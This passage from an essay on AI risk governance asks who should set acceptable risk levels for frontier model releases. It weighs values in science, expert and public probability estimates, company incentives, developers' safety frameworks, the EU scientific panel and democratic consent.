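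The argument has limits. Douglas accepts that values matter little when there is almost no chance of error or an error would affect nobody outside the field. Wanting a model to be safe is also not evidence that it is safe.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to others

Jeffrey (1956) replies in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. People may also use the same finding for several decisions. A 99% chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for vaccinating monkeys but not children, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know who will receive it.

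Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 99% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 99%, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. This is true but often unimportant, because a large and well-designed test can leave little doubt about the figure. Jeffrey himself made a more damaging concession, that many statisticians thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning a probability.

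For AI, Jeffrey's approach works well with narrow, repeatable measurements. An evaluator can report that attackers got past a safeguard in 23 of 1,000 attempts, give the margin of error, and leave a hospital or a bank to decide whether the safeguard is good enough. The evaluator still has to choose which attacks to try, but can describe that choice.

Expert probability estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether a risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because the estimates are rough and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety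 research were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Either way, the probability an official gets will depend on which experts they ask.

Advisers can hedge by giving a range or stating their assumptions, as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also concludes that, for practical reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgements. An evaluator who has to summarise a wide spread of possibilities as "low", "moderate" or "high" has to make such judgements too. METR and Anthropic can agree that a risk is "very low but not negligible" without telling readers whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

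There is still a good democratic reason to keep the two tasks as separate as possible. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, traces one version of it to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who defended value-free science on the basis of its proper place in a democracy. If evaluators quietly adjust their findings to get the decision they prefer, they take that decision away from everyone else. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, offers a practical compromise in which advisers state any social values as separate premises and set out several policies that serve different goals. For example, an AI evaluator could report what follows if a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and if it is a hundred times as bad.

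### When a release pays only for the company

People can agree completely on a probability and still disagree about a release. Suppose a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. The company could pay at most $10 billion before it went bankrupt, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. The people harmed bear the other $90 million. If the company expects to gain $50 million from the release and nobody else gains anything, the sums look like this:

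| | For the company | For society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $100 million |
| Result | $40 million better off | $50 million worse off |
| Highest probability at which release pays | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The last row shows why a more precise estimate may not settle the argument. At any probability between 0.05% and 0.5%, the release is worth the risk for the company but not for society, even if the company understands the risk and is honest about it. If the experts can say only that the probability is between 0.01% and 1%, their range includes both limits, and each side can find support in it.

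Some companies judge risk by their "risk-bearing capacity", the amount of risk they can take without endangering their own stability or goals. In this example, that method would make the problem worse. If a $10 billion loss would destroy the company, a $100 billion loss is no worse for the company, but it is worse for the people harmed.

The example leaves out benefits to customers. If customers would gain $80 million beyond what they pay, the release would then be worth $30 million to society, although those who gain may not be those at risk. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion would correct the company's incentive, if an insurer could price it and would sell it. But money is a poor measure of deaths, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis is badly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify.

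### Developers and their own thresholds

Developers have a strong claim to estimate the risk, because they know their models best. For the most part, they also decide how much risk to accept. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set their own thresholds for "intolerable" risk, while 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds too. Eastland reported that the White House Accord likewise leaves companies responsible for policing themselves.

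Frontier AI companies have explained little about how they chose their risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined 12 companies' policies in 2025. None of the companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI's figure was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept, so outsiders could not use these figures to object to a release.

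Anthropic and OpenAI also had clauses that let them take competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released a dangerous model without adequate protection, its own model would add little risk. That may be true of one release, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising while each company's contribution looks small.

In a 2023 Marketplace interview, *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, Rumman Chowdhury objected to developers' claim to special authority, comparing it to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. The comparison is a little unfair to developers who have asked for regulation, but it is right about incentives. A company that knows exactly how dangerous its model is may still gain from a release that makes everyone else worse off.

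### The EU's scientific panel

Expert panels can check a developer's risk estimate without having a stake in its profits. The European Commission has appointed a 60-member panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities, with members serving two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel focuses on general-purpose models, systemic risk and evaluation methods.

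Besides giving advice, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission can then demand information and evaluate the model, but it does not have to, and the panel itself cannot order a company to do anything.

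This is a sensible division of work, though the panel's decisions still involve value judgments. Its sixty scientists must agree on how much evidence gives them "reason to suspect" a risk. If they wait for strong evidence, an alert may come too late, but if they issue many false alarms, officials may stop listening. Walter Quattrociocchi, a panel member, told Key4biz in *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI* that the important question is under what conditions people can use a system with sufficient assurance for a given task. Scientists can measure a system's reliability, but they have no special authority to decide for everyone else how much reliability is sufficient.

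### Elected governments and the people exposed

Elected governments have a better claim than AI companies to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because voters can vote them out. They can also set one limit for every developer, which would remove companies' excuse that a competitor is already taking the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are now setting risk tolerances that should come from democratic deliberation.

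Governments, however, have interests of their own. *Safety Co-Option* cites the risk researcher Chauncey Starr's observation that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to preserving the regime, while democracies also consider the risk to individuals. A government that wants a model for its army may accept risks that its citizens would refuse. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 American adults in May 2026, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

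An election also represents only one country's voters. A Kenyan who has never used an American model could suffer if it helped someone start a pandemic, but cannot vote in the United States. Such people have a strong moral claim to a say. They cannot each have a veto, because any one person could then block a release, even one that might help find a treatment for someone else. It is more workable to require whoever decides to take their potential losses into account, explain the decision to them and arrange compensation in advance.

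### What polls and public events show

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found that most Americans want more caution. In a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders.

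Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending September 20. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When made to choose, 73% prioritized safe development over staying ahead of other countries, while 23% prioritized staying ahead.

People were less decisive when they did not have to choose. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Doing both would be hard without an international agreement. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18 and weighted the sample to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

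The wording of a question also affects poll results. Quinnipiac found 73% of people very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey. The results are compatible, since a person can reasonably worry about a small chance of extinction. But neither figure shows what chance people would accept, or what they would want in return.

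A deliberative exercise could get closer to an answer. Organisers would choose people at random, let them question developers and critics over several days, and then ask them to weigh specific benefits against specific risks. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion on AI in law, argues for measuring such trade-offs as well as general worry.

*Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a public event at Harvard University where the audience answered questions before and after. Beforehand, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, far above that of AI researchers. The audience members had chosen to attend, so their answers cannot show what a representative group would conclude.

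### Whether the public knows enough

One objection to giving the public a say is that most people know little about AI. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey analysis, warns that people may not understand the probabilities they give and that their answers may depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Harvard audience's estimates are a good reason not to set policy by averaging the public's guesses.

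This objection applies to estimating a risk, but people do not need expertise to consent to one. A surgeon may know that an operation has a 2% chance of killing the patient, but the patient has the right to refuse it even if they could not have worked out that figure. The surgeon's training gives no special insight into how much this patient values a longer life or fears an early death. Similarly, an engineer who can train a frontier model has no special authority to decide what risk a stranger should bear.

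The comparison with surgery is imperfect because each patient decides only for themselves, whereas a decision about a frontier model applies to everyone, so some people will face a risk they voted against. Consent also means little if people are badly mistaken about the risk. Someone who thinks a disaster is almost certain might reject a release they would accept with better information. The public therefore needs the experts' estimates, though people don't have to become experts themselves.

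### What each decider would need to know

| Decider | What it is best placed to decide | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether its model stays within a limit that others have set | Its own tests and incident records, outside criticism, and an estimate of the losses other people would bear |
| Expert panel | How likely the harm is, and how uncertain that estimate is | Full methods and results, including failed tests, and enough access to repeat the important ones |
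| Elected government | Where to set the limit, and what to do when a company exceeds it | The range of estimates and the assumptions behind them, who would gain and lose, and how much the company could pay |
| People exposed | Whether to support the limit and the officials who set it | The main estimates in plain language, the experts' disagreements, the expected benefits and the reasons for the decision |

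The people exposed to a risk need less secret information than others who evaluate it. They can judge whether the benefits justify the risk without seeing a model's weights, its training methods or the steps of a biology experiment. The usual reasons for redacting a risk report therefore don't justify hiding how likely a company thinks a disaster is, or what probability it has decided to accept.
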